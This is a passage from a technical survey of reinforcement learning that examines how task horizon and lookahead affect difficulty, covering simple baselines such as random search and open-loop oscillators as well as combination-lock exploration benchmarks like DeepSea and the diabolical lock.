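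More direct evidence comes from changing the method while keeping the data the same. One change shortens the chain of estimates by using n-step values, with n equal to 25 in the puzzles and 50 elsewhere. Another splits the policy into a high-level policy that picks a subgoal n steps ahead and a low-level policy that picks actions to reach it, so neither has to work out how a distant goal affects the next movement. SHARSA, introduced by Park and colleagues, makes both changes. The table gives success rates after 1 million of 5 million training updates.

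| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes, 1 billion steps of data | 20 buttons, 100 million steps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC (learns values by bootstrapping) | Nothing | 0% | 19% |
| SAC+BC with n-step values | Value learning | 0% | 19% |
| Flow BC (imitates the data) | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Flow BC with subgoals | Policy | 20% | 3% |
| SHARSA | Both | 20% | 91% |

By the end of training, n-step values had also substantially improved results on many tasks, and SHARSA was the only method with meaningful success on all four. With eight cubes, however, more data barely raised SHARSA's success rate. At the stage of training shown in the table, it was 18 percent with 10 million steps of data and 20 percent with 1 billion.

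### Distant goals can spoil nearby ones

Long horizons can also harm a policy that doesn't learn values. Many goal-reaching agents learn from recordings by treating a later state as the goal of an earlier action. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, varied how far ahead these training goals were. In the tests, a perfect planner gave every policy a series of nearby subgoals, always the same distance away, so policies trained on distant goals had the same task as those trained on nearby goals.

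Policies that imitated recorded actions got much worse at reaching the nearby subgoals as their training goals became more distant. Policies that also used learned values declined less, and how much less depended on the training method.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much a goal reveals about the next action. Suppose a robot is recorded moving three cubes in random order. The arrangement after one move reveals which cube the robot moved first (log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits). The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it reveals nothing about the first move. Zhou and colleagues prove that this information never increases as the goal gets further away, provided the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state.

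A network that learns mostly from uninformative goals may learn to ignore goals in general. As training goals became more distant, the trained policies' actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state, even when the test goal was close. Replacing some training goals with unrelated states had the same effect. Some policies still did well when a limited share of their training goals were distant, so distance alone did not determine the damage.

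To test the explanation, Zhou and colleagues modified an existing method in which a policy for distant goals learns from a policy trained only on nearby goals. They required the two policies to respond similarly to small changes in the state. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Existing method | With the added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Move two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Move three cubes | 4% | 30% |
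| Move four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 26% | 41% |
| Move one cube, two others present | 18% | 74% |
| Move one cube, three others present | 2% | 35% |

The tasks in the last two rows are short because they involve moving a single cube. The original policies still mostly failed, and the added requirement helped without giving them more lookahead. Their failures therefore had more to do with how they had learned to use the state and the goal than with how far ahead they could plan.

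### Whether this contradicts a short effective horizon

Park and colleagues' lock shows how these findings can be consistent with short lookahead. A random player reaches the goal sooner, on average, from a later state than from an earlier one. Without a time limit, the exact values of random play therefore rank the correct action first in every state, so k is 1 for a lock of any length. But no learner could estimate those values from rollouts in the 256-state version, because a random player would need around 10^77 steps to get through it. DQN can learn from the recorded data instead, but its errors then build up through bootstrapping.

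Park and colleagues studied how accurately a network can learn values through a long chain of its own estimates, which neither k nor H measures. SQIRL avoids long chains, since it does not bootstrap at all with k = 1 and bootstraps only four times with k = 5. Its 5^k factor reflects the same build-up of errors that Park and colleagues observed.

Their results are evidence against the stronger claim that length hardly matters once the required lookahead is short. Nobody has calculated k for the robotics tasks, so how much lookahead they require is still unknown. The definitions of k and H assume a finite set of actions, but a robot's movements are continuous.

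SHARSA gives some indirect evidence. Its value function estimates how well the recorded behaviour would do, and that behaviour was competent movements in a random order. At each decision, SHARSA draws 32 subgoals and picks the one with the highest value. This closely resembles GORP with k = 1, except that each step of lookahead covers 25 or 50 movements and the random play is at the level of cubes and buttons. Using estimates of optimal values instead did not improve the results.

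In the 20-button puzzle, this single greedy choice was enough for a 91 percent success rate. With eight cubes, SHARSA reached one of the five test goals 93 percent of the time and the other four at most 3 percent of the time. The low success rates on those four goals could come from inaccurate values, poor imitation of the recorded movements, or a need to plan several cube moves together.

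## Simple, open-loop and random-search methods that rival deep reinforcement learning

Another way to find out what a task requires is to remove parts of an agent and see whether it still succeeds. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups tried this on standard benchmarks, removing the deep network, the learned value estimates, gradual learning and even the agent's view of its surroundings. Scores often dropped little or not at all.

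Most of these experiments used locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated robot, such as a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid, earns reward for moving forward. The agent sets the force of every motor at each step, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

### Removing the deep network

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) replaced the usual neural network with a linear policy. This policy sets each motor's force to a weighted sum of the robot's joint positions, velocities and similar readings, plus a constant. A slightly richer version, the RBF policy, first passes the readings through a fixed layer of sine functions with random weights. They trained both policies with natural policy gradient, which is closely related to TRPO, the predecessor of PPO.

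In five of six tasks, the linear policy scored within 14 percent of published results for deep networks trained with TRPO. In the sixth, Swimmer, it scored nearly three times as much as the networks. The RBF policy outscored the networks in every task except Ant.

A linear policy computes each action by multiplying the current readings by fixed weights, so it does no search. Training was less simple, because Rajeswaran and colleagues still learned a value function to judge which actions had turned out well.

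### Removing value estimates

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, kept the deep network but removed the value function. Their method adds random noise to all the network's weights, plays an episode with the altered network and records the total reward. After n such trials, it updates the weights θ:

θ ← θ + α/(nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ),

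where εᵢ is the noise in trial i, Fᵢ the total reward, σ the size of the noise and α the step size. The weights therefore move toward the changes that came with high totals. The method never works out which action earned a reward.

Evolution strategies has an advantage in long episodes. A policy-gradient method tries random actions at all T steps and then estimates how each one affected the return. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of this estimate grows nearly in proportion to T, unless discounting or a value function reduces it at the risk of bias. Evolution strategies makes one random choice per episode, the change to the weights, so the corresponding term does not grow with T. When Salimans and colleagues varied how long each action lasted in Pong from one to four frames, the number of decisions in a game changed about fourfold, but learning took around 100 updates in every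 case. Each update still requires complete episodes, so longer tasks need more environment steps.

They also compared the method with A3C, a leading deep method at the time, on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies used about three times as many frames but a similar amount of computation. It did better in 23 games and worse in 28, and the differences were often huge:

| Game | Evolution strategies | A3C |
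|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 13,752 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 53 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need thousands of actions to reach the first reward. If every altered network scores zero, the scores don't show which alterations the update should favor.

### Random search over linear policies

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, removed both the deep network and the value estimates. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), starts with a linear policy whose weights M are all zero and repeats four lines:

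1. Draw N random directions δ, each a table of numbers the same shape as M.
2. For every direction, play one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Keep the b directions whose better episode scored highest.
4. Update the weights:

M ← M + α/(bσ_R) × Σ [r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ)] δ.

The sum covers the b directions from line 3, r is an episode's total reward, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b totals. If adding δ earns 300 points and subtracting it earns 200, the weights move toward δ. Dividing by σ_R keeps the steps a reasonable size. On the humanoid, small changes to a good policy can cause a fall, so the totals vary more as training goes on. Without the division, the steps would be about a thousand times larger by the 300th update than at the start. ARS also rescales each sensor reading using its average and spread, and it could not train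 the humanoid without this rescaling.

| Task | Deep network, TRPO | Linear, natural gradient | Linear, ARS (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 131 | 366 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,668 | 3,651 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,800 | 4,149 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,594 | 5,234 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 5,007 | 4,607 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,482 | 6,440 | 11,600 |

The last column overstates ARS's typical performance, because it gives the highest score from any setting and any of three runs. It still shows that linear policies can reach these scores. ARS also needed fewer episodes than TRPO to reach fixed score thresholds in four of the five tasks where Mania and colleagues could compare them.

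ARS scored lower than some other deep methods. After a million steps of Walker, ARS averaged 894 points and PPO about 3,500. After ten million steps of HalfCheetah, ARS scored 5,024 and soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep method that reuses stored experience, scored about 11,500.

Because ARS takes little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 100 random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run. ARS found good policies about 70 percent of the time, but only 20 percent in Walker. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. With this much variation, the usual comparison of three to five runs per method is weak evidence that one method is better.

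ARS also required a change to the humanoid's reward. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, so standing still for a whole episode earns almost 5,000. A policy that starts to walk usually falls early and loses most of that. The bonus works like a deceptive reward, and ARS produced policies that only stood still before Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. The bonus also inflates published scores. TRPO's 6,482 is only about 1,500 points more than a motionless humanoid would get.

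### Guessing the weights

In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 small networks with random weights for each of three designs, ran each one for 20 episodes without training, and recorded its average score. The largest design had two hidden layers of four units. The five tasks were classic control problems, and the thresholds for solving them came from public leaderboards.

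| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best random network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 90 | 96.1 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −72.8 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

In CartPole, a task Oller and colleagues call trivial, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart for 200 steps. More than 3 percent of the random linear networks solved it, so random guessing finds a solution after about 30 guesses on average.

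Mountain Car seems to require foresight. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. In the continuous version, the agent loses points for using the engine, so an agent that doesn't look far enough ahead to see the reward at the top does best by staying put. The best linear network stayed put and scored zero. Yet one of the 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers scored 96.1 with 28 weights. It needed no planning because the car's position and velocity are enough to determine which way to push.

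Guessing weights failed on Pendulum, where even the best network was far from the threshold. Oller and colleagues did not test tasks with images as input, since these need larger networks, which have far too many weights to guess.

### Removing the agent's view of the environment

All the policies so far react to the robot's current state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed this too. Their policy is open-loop, and moves each joint i in a fixed rhythm:

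desired position = aᵢ sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the size of the movement, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, roughly as a leg swings forward and then pushes against the ground. All joints share these two speeds. A standard search algorithm, CMA-ES, chooses the parameters by trying out different values and comparing total rewards, much as ARS does.

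The policy can compute every desired position before the episode starts. The system as a whole still uses some feedback, because a simple controller compares each joint's actual position with the desired one and sets the motor's force accordingly. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

The open-loop policies have about a dozen parameters on average. ARS policies have 7 times as many, PPO policies 800 times as many and SAC policies 27,000 times as many. The published solution for Swimmer reduces to two numbers, a frequency of 0.62 strokes per second and a delay between the two joints. At 25 decisions per second, one stroke takes about 40 steps, so the 1,000-step task consists of roughly 25 identical strokes.

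The next table shows average scores over ten runs of a million steps each. DDPG is an older deep method that adapts Q-learning to continuous actions.

| Task | Oscillators | ARS | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
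| Walker | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

The oscillators had the best score in Swimmer and roughly matched PPO overall. (PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker are identical, even in their margins of error, so one may be a copying mistake.) In the other four tasks, SAC scored between two and more than four times as high as the oscillators. Tripling the oscillators' training budget raised their scores in those tasks by more than half, but SAC's scores were still much higher.

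Ant, Hopper and Walker also give a point for each step without a fall, so up to 1,000 points of each score may come from staying upright. In Ant, a version of the oscillators that moved all joints in unison still scored 1,167, so the oscillators' result there is weak evidence that a fixed rhythm can make the robot walk well. Swimmer and HalfCheetah have no such bonus, so their scores are better evidence.

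Swimmer also illustrates the difference between learning with a long discount horizon and learning a policy that plans. Raffin and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 for the deep methods in this task, a discount horizon of 10,000 steps, and PPO reached 334. Mania and colleagues quote an earlier PPO result of about 110 after the same number of steps. The software had changed in the meantime, but the gap suggests that PPO must weight distant rewards heavily to discover a good stroke, even though two numbers are enough to describe the stroke itself.

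The oscillators use no sensors, so their scores did not change when Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor, fixed it at zero, or fixed it at a large constant value. SAC's scores fell sharply, and those of ARS and PPO fell less. When SAC was trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the readings and performed much better when the sensor failed, so the sensor had not been necessary. Random pushes did reduce the oscillators' scores, because an open-loop policy cannot correct for them.

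Finally, Raffin and colleagues transferred policies from a simulator to a real, cat-sized robot with four legs and springs in its joints. SAC walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where its rapid, jerky commands worked poorly. The oscillators walked at 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the real robot, which was then the fastest walk recorded for that robot. The researchers deliberately left out the usual remedies for SAC's problem, such as varying the simulated physics during training, so the comparison does not show how well a deep policy trained with those remedies would have walked.

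### Memorizing Atari games

An open-loop policy does not need a rhythm if the environment always responds in the same way. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running Atari games in research, originally started each game in the same state and had no randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this. It builds a tree of every action sequence it has tried, records the rewards, and works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence. It then replays that sequence, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. Like GORP, it produces a list of actions, but it does not judge them by random play.

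In an earlier test, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposed sticky actions as a remedy, which means that the previous action has a 25 percent chance of being repeated. Laidlaw and colleagues later added the same rule to BRIDGE. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
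|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in every game, while DQN lost little or nothing. If a memorized sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. An agent that watches the screen usually only has to cope with a delay of about a frame.

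Simpler remedies work less well. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps has no effect in Freeway, and elsewhere the Brute can memorize a good sequence for each starting point. Replacing some actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q*bert, one wrong jump off the pyramid loses a life, but with sticky actions a careful player can stop before the edge. Sticky actions soon became a common default. In tests with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for deep reinforcement learning, they usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher.

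The Brute played Freeway poorly even without sticky actions, although most of the short versions of the game in BRIDGE need only one step of lookahead. Like GORP in Pong, the Brute cannot apply what it learned in one crossing to another.

Sticky actions test whether an agent reacts to what happens, but not how far ahead it looks, since a linear policy also reacts and does no lookahead.

### Implications for lookahead

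These results show that a policy can get a high score in some 1,000-step tasks without comparing possible futures when it acts. The oscillators are the clearest case, because they follow the same motion whatever happens.

Distant consequences may still matter in these tasks. Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on the linear quadratic regulator, a classic control problem in which a system drifts away from a target and the controller is penalized for both the drift and the effort of correcting it. Suppose, in a single-variable version of their example, that the deviation grows by 1 percent per step, and that the cost of each step is 0.001 times the square of the deviation, plus the square of the correction. An agent that counts only the current step never corrects anything, because a correction raises the current cost and reduces only later ones. An agent that ignores all costs beyond its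 lookahead must look at least 11 steps ahead to make corrections large enough to stop the growth.

Over an unlimited number of steps, the best policy is to correct about 4.2 percent of the deviation at each step. Calculating that percentage requires accounting for all future steps, but applying it takes one multiplication. ARS found nearly optimal policies for the original three-variable problem, but a method that first estimated how the system behaves needed far less data.

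Random search also takes the whole future into account during training because it scores complete episodes, so its success does not show that H is small. H measures how hard it is to find good actions by trying them one at a time and playing randomly afterwards, whereas random search tries out whole policies. For example, the ten-step combination lock with three actions has an H just under 10, and GORP needs millions of steps to open it even if the correct sequence is the same action ten times. A learner that considers only policies that repeat one action opens that lock within three episodes. Conversely, random search over linear policies can fail on a task that GORP solves easily, if the task requires a nonlinear policy.

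The lock also shows how much a restricted set of policies can help. Raffin and colleagues chose sine waves because walking and swimming are rhythmic, made all joints share the same speeds, and set suitable search ranges for each robot. They present this use of prior knowledge as a lesson for robotics. But it means people did part of the search in advance, so more information went into the policy than its few adjustable parameters suggest.

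A common reply to these results is that the benchmarks are too easy, and the researchers who developed the simple methods largely agree. Mania and colleagues warn that the field may be overfitting to a handful of tasks whose best possible scores nobody knows. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that the robots always start in nearly the same position, so a policy only has to work in the narrow range of states it normally visits. Their trained walkers fell over after small pushes and could not get up.

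Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore made harder versions, in which the walker sometimes starts lying on the ground and has to stand up first. A linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the alternatives. An RBF policy with 500 sine features did best, ahead of a deep network. At least in this case, handling more varied situations required a somewhat richer policy but not search.

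The reply limits what anyone can conclude about other tasks, because a robot that repeats a stride never has to choose between plans that diverge for hundreds of steps, as a player of chess or Go might. But the reply also implies that a task can last 1,000 steps and still be easy, so something other than the number of steps must determine whether a task requires lookahead.

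## Environments built to defeat short lookahead

Researchers have designed some tasks to make short lookahead fail in one of two ways. In a combination lock, k is only 1, but the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with T. With a deceptive reward, the wrong action has the highest value under random play, so more rollouts only make the agent more likely to choose it.

### A reward that comes too early

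Laidlaw and colleagues use a deceptive reward to prove that lookahead must sometimes cover the whole episode. In their T-step task, one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 at the last step. A different first action earns 3/4 immediately, and all other rewards are zero.

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and four steps. Going right four times earns 1, and going left at the first step earns 3/4. The value of going right first depends on the lookahead depth:

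1. With k = 1, the agent goes right once and leaves the other three steps to chance. Random play goes right three times in a row once in eight attempts, so going right is worth 1/8.
2. With k = 2, the agent tries all four pairs of actions. The best pair that starts with right is right, right. Two steps remain, and the value is 1/4.
3. With k = 3, the best of the eight sequences leaves one step to chance, and the value is 1/2.
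4. With k = 4, the agent tries all sixteen sequences and finds the one that earns 1.

Going left is worth 3/4 at every depth, so the agent goes right only if k = 4. Without the early reward, this task would be a combination lock. Going left would be worth nothing, so a value of 1/8 for going right would be enough for an agent with k = 1 to choose correctly.

In general, the correct first action is worth 1/A^(T − k), which is at most 1/2 when the lookahead is one step too short. Making the early reward smaller reduces the required lookahead only slightly, because each additional step of lookahead multiplies the value of the correct action by A. With two actions, 100 steps and an early reward of 0.001, the agent still needs a lookahead of 91 steps.

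These values are exact, but noisy estimates can help. In the four-step task with k = 3 and a single rollout per sequence, three moves to the right get a score of 1 half the time, which beats 3/4. GORP therefore solves the task half the time, so H is 3 even though the smallest sufficient k is 4. With two rollouts per sequence, both must succeed, so the chance of solving the task falls to a quarter.

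An improving policy can also replace deep lookahead, as in Karwowski and Douglas's mountain race. Suppose the agent calculates the value of random play in every state and switches to the greedy policy. That policy goes left at the start but right in every state along the right-hand path, where only going right has a value above zero. If the agent then evaluates the first move assuming it will follow this policy afterwards, going right is worth 1. Two rounds of one-step lookahead therefore solve the task at any length, provided the agent has exact values for states that random play almost never reaches.

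### From lock to deceptive reward in DeepSea

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) includes a task called DeepSea that combines the two difficulties. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. The action that moves it right varies from square to square but stays the same across episodes. Each move to the right incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving right at every step gives a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that acts at random gets this reward on average once in 2^N episodes.

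The penalties along the best path total only 0.01, but in larger grids that is enough to make random play misleading. In an N × N grid, an agent that searches k steps ahead and then plays randomly goes right only if 2^−(N − k) is greater than 0.01k/N. In a 10 × 10 grid, k = 1 is enough, because the first move to the right carries a penalty of 0.001 and leaves a chance of about 0.002 that random play will earn the final reward. In a 12 × 12 grid, that chance is smaller than the penalty, so k = 1 is not enough.

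| Rows and columns (N) | Smallest sufficient k |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 30 | 23 |
| 50 | 44 |

Osband and colleagues tested three algorithms on grids of 10 to 50 rows, with 10,000 episodes each. DQN and A2C, a relative of PPO, explore by acting partly at random, and both failed on large grids. Bootstrapped DQN succeeded on them. It trains several Q-functions on different samples of the data and follows one for a whole episode. If that Q-function overestimates the value of the unexplored right-hand side, the agent keeps heading there instead of changing direction at every step.

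*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports depth limits for runs of up to 100,000 episodes. Methods without an exploration mechanism reach a depth of about 14, where random play would succeed about six times in 100,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN reaches about 50. VAPOR-lite, the paper's own exploration method, solved a depth of 100 within 40,000 episodes.

### Why optimism opens a lock

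Foster and Rakhlin use the combination lock to explain why reinforcement learning needs strategic exploration. An agent that acts at random learns nothing about which actions are correct until it happens to perform the whole sequence. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons, shows this for Q-learning with values that start at zero. Every value stays at zero until the agent completes the sequence, because every reward before that is zero.

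An optimistic learner such as R-MAX, which favours untried actions, does far better. Suppose a lock has 100 steps and ten actions, and the learner can see which position it has reached. In the first position, it tries one action after another and records that nine of them lead to a dead end. The tenth leads to the second position, where all ten actions are untried and therefore look valuable. In the next episode, the learner repeats the correct first action and tries a new one in the second position. It needs at most ten episodes per position, or about a thousand in total, while random play would need around 10^100.

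This works because the learner can recognize where it is and plan a route back. To test an action in position 60, it must first carry out 59 correct actions that have not yet earned any reward. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration. The learner needs long-range planning during training, but this takes little compute because it can run value iteration on its map of 101 states.

Changing how the agent practises can also reduce the experience it needs, without changing the correct sequence of actions. *TorsionNet* (2020), which applies reinforcement learning to finding the shapes of molecules, analyzes a curriculum of locks that grow one step at a time, much like the chains in *h1*. With this curriculum, even a learner that explores at random needs only on the order of AT³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023)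 instead lets the learner reset the simulator to earlier states where its estimates are uncertain. This greatly reduced the experience that Bootstrapped DQN needed in a DeepSea grid of 50 rows.

### The diabolical lock

Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, built a much harder version called the diabolical combination lock. It has up to 100 steps and ten actions. Each step has two good states and one bad state. Each good state has its own correct action, which leads at random to one of the two good states at the next step. Any other action leads to the next step's bad state, and the agent then stays in bad states for the rest of the episode. The last correct action earns 1, but a wrong action in a good state earns 0.1 half the time.

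The agent observes the state only indirectly. In the 100-step version, it receives 128 numbers that mix the state with the step number and add noise. Random play succeeds with probability 10^−100. Memorizing a list of actions would also fail, because the two good states require different actions at about 90 of the 100 steps, and the agent ends up in one or the other at random.

Even with its misleading reward, this lock does not require deep lookahead. An agent that stays in the good states can still collect the small reward later, so it loses nothing by waiting. The correct action therefore has the highest exact value under random play, but its lead at the first step is less than 10^−98. Ordinary discounting reverses this ranking because the small reward is worth less when collected a step later.

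The table shows the longest lock each algorithm solved. Misra and colleagues allowed 10 million episodes and required half of the optimal return.

| Algorithm | How it explores | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, A2C | Partly random actions | 3 |
| PPO or A2C with a bonus | Extra reward for unfamiliar observations | 25 |
| HOMER | Learns to reach every hidden state | 100 |
| BRIEE | Bonus based on learned hidden states | 100 |

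Agents trained with PPO or A2C learned to take the small reward. The bonus in the second row is random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large for observations unlike any the agent has seen, and the agent receives this error as extra reward. This bonus was enough for 25 steps but not for 50.

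HOMER, Misra and colleagues' own algorithm, ignores the reward at first and works forward one step at a time. It uses the policies it has already learned to reach each state at the previous step, then takes a random action. It therefore needs only one correct guess at a time, with a one in ten chance, rather than 100 in a row. Next it trains a network to distinguish real transitions from fake ones, made by replacing the resulting observation with one from another transition. To do this well, the network has to group observations by the hidden state behind them. HOMER then trains a policy to reach each group and moves on to the next step.

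Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, had earlier used a similar idea on simpler locks. Their method needed exponentially less experience than Q-learning with naive exploration, even when Q-learning was given the hidden states, so exploration was a major obstacle separate from interpreting the observations. But their method failed on the diabolical lock at every length. It distinguishes hidden states by what came before them, and the two good states have the same past, so it chose the same action in both.

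Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, introduced BRIEE, which also solved locks of up to 100 steps and needed fewer episodes than HOMER. They reused HOMER's published results, which counted half the optimal return as success, but required BRIEE to reach the full return, so the comparison probably understates BRIEE's advantage. In a separate test with 30 steps, they replaced the misleading reward with a small reward for every correct move, and BRIEE learned a lock of the same length about twice as fast.

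### Observations that never repeat

HOMER and BRIEE succeed because a fairly simple network can learn to identify the hidden state from the observation. If there is no pattern linking observations to states, optimism stops working, because an optimistic learner has to recognize a state to know which actions it has tried there. If every observation is new, every action looks untried, and the learner cannot detect whether it has left the correct path.

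Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied locks of this kind. Each hidden state can produce any of an exponentially large set of observations, and the assignment of observations to states is arbitrary. The learner has a list of candidate policies and must find one nearly as good as the best on the list. Krishnamurthy et al. asked whether more control over the environment would help the learner.

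| What the learner can do | Episodes or queries needed |
|---|---|
| Ask a simulator about any observation and action | Exponential in T |
| Start episodes from a varied set of states | Exponential in T if no candidate policy is optimal in every state |
| Start from varied states and also return to any earlier state | Polynomial in T with few hidden states |

The simulator in the first row does not help because observations from the correct path are exponentially rarer than the others, so any observation the learner picks to query almost certainly comes from a dead end. For the second row, Krishnamurthy and colleagues added decoy states that an ordinary episode never reaches. The decoys reverse the reward for the last action. As a result, when the learner starts from the varied set of states, every fixed sequence of actions succeeds exactly half the time, and the learner gets no information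 about the code.

The positive result in the third row requires starting states that cover the environment especially well. The learner can then build a small model that predicts every candidate policy's return without learning how all the observations arise.

They left open whether varied starting states are enough if the list does contain an optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, August 2026) settled the question with results obtained using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The answer depends on how well the starting states cover the environment. Even if no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the starting distribution includes it, the number of episodes needed can still be exponential in T. The number is exponential only in the square root of T under a stronger condition, which limits how likely any single action is to lead to a particular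 next state, relative to how often the starting distribution includes that state.

To achieve this, Li divides the episode into √T blocks and learns the last block first. A 100-step episode has ten blocks of ten steps. Within a block, the learner acts at random, which takes on the order of 2^10 episodes with two actions. It then follows the policy it has already learned for the later blocks. Errors multiply only at the nine boundaries between blocks, whereas an older method lets them multiply at every step. The guarantee is still far from practical, because its main factor for 100 steps is about 10^24 with two actions and a ratio of at most 8 in the stronger condition.

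In all these exponential cases, a fixed list of actions earns the highest possible return from the normal starting state. In Li's square-root case, the list for 100 steps is a ten-action sequence repeated ten times.

### Hard to discover, easy to carry out

The agent searches for a lock's code entirely during training. Once it has the code of an ordinary lock, it needs no lookahead to open it. The same is true of Laidlaw and colleagues' deceptive task, where k equals the full length of the episode but the solution is to go right four times. The diabolical lock requires the agent to react to what it observes, but the policies HOMER learns for it are simple, with one linear rule for each step.

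A lock can require search at decision time only if its code changes. If every episode has a new code and the agent gets one attempt, what the agent has to do depends on what it can see.

| What the agent sees | How it can open the lock |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the code | Guess |
| The code itself | Copy it, one action at a time |
| Rules that determine the code | Work out the code from the rules |

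In the first case, more computation doesn't help, because the agent has no information to work with. If it had many attempts per episode and could see how far it got, it could explore within the episode the way an optimistic learner explores across episodes.

Only the last case can require search, and it does not always. Suppose the code is a setting of 100 switches, and the agent sees a list of conditions that the setting must satisfy. If the first switch must be on and every other condition relates a switch to the one before it, the agent can set the switches from left to right. But a condition might involve three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". Satisfying many such conditions is the 3-SAT problem, and all known methods for solving it take exponential time in the worst case. There are far too many possible puzzles for a network to memorize the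 answers.

Acting well can take a lot of computation even when k is small. This puzzle has a k of 1 because it is a goal task, but a switch setting has a value above zero under random play exactly when a solution is still possible, and checking whether one is possible can be as hard as solving the puzzle. The network can learn these values during training if the puzzle never changes, but if every episode has a new puzzle, the agent has to compute or estimate them when it acts.

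Such puzzles are varied, which favours internal search in Hubinger and colleagues' model, whereas a 100-step lock with a fixed code presents only one situation.

### How common these tasks are

DeepSea and the diabolical lock are artificial, so results on them don't show how often such difficulties arise elsewhere. The results from BRIDGE give a rough idea for short video games and gridworlds. Of the 155 tasks, PPO failed on 24 where k was 1, as in a lock, and on another 36 where k was larger, as with a deceptive reward. Both figures are upper limits on how often these obstacles stopped PPO, since it can fail for other reasons. Fully deceptive tasks seem to be rarer. Among the four Atari games that BRIDGE includes at many lengths, no version needs a lookahead as long as the episode.

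The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the best-known natural example of a lock-like task. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* lists it with Private Eye, Venture and Pitfall as a difficult exploration problem. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before earning any points, and most players that act at random die long before that.

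The game is more forgiving than a true lock, because many sequences of button presses lead to the key and a wrong press is often harmless. Its rooms are also the same in every game, so a player who has found the route never has to work it out again, although with sticky actions the player must still watch the screen and correct the timing.

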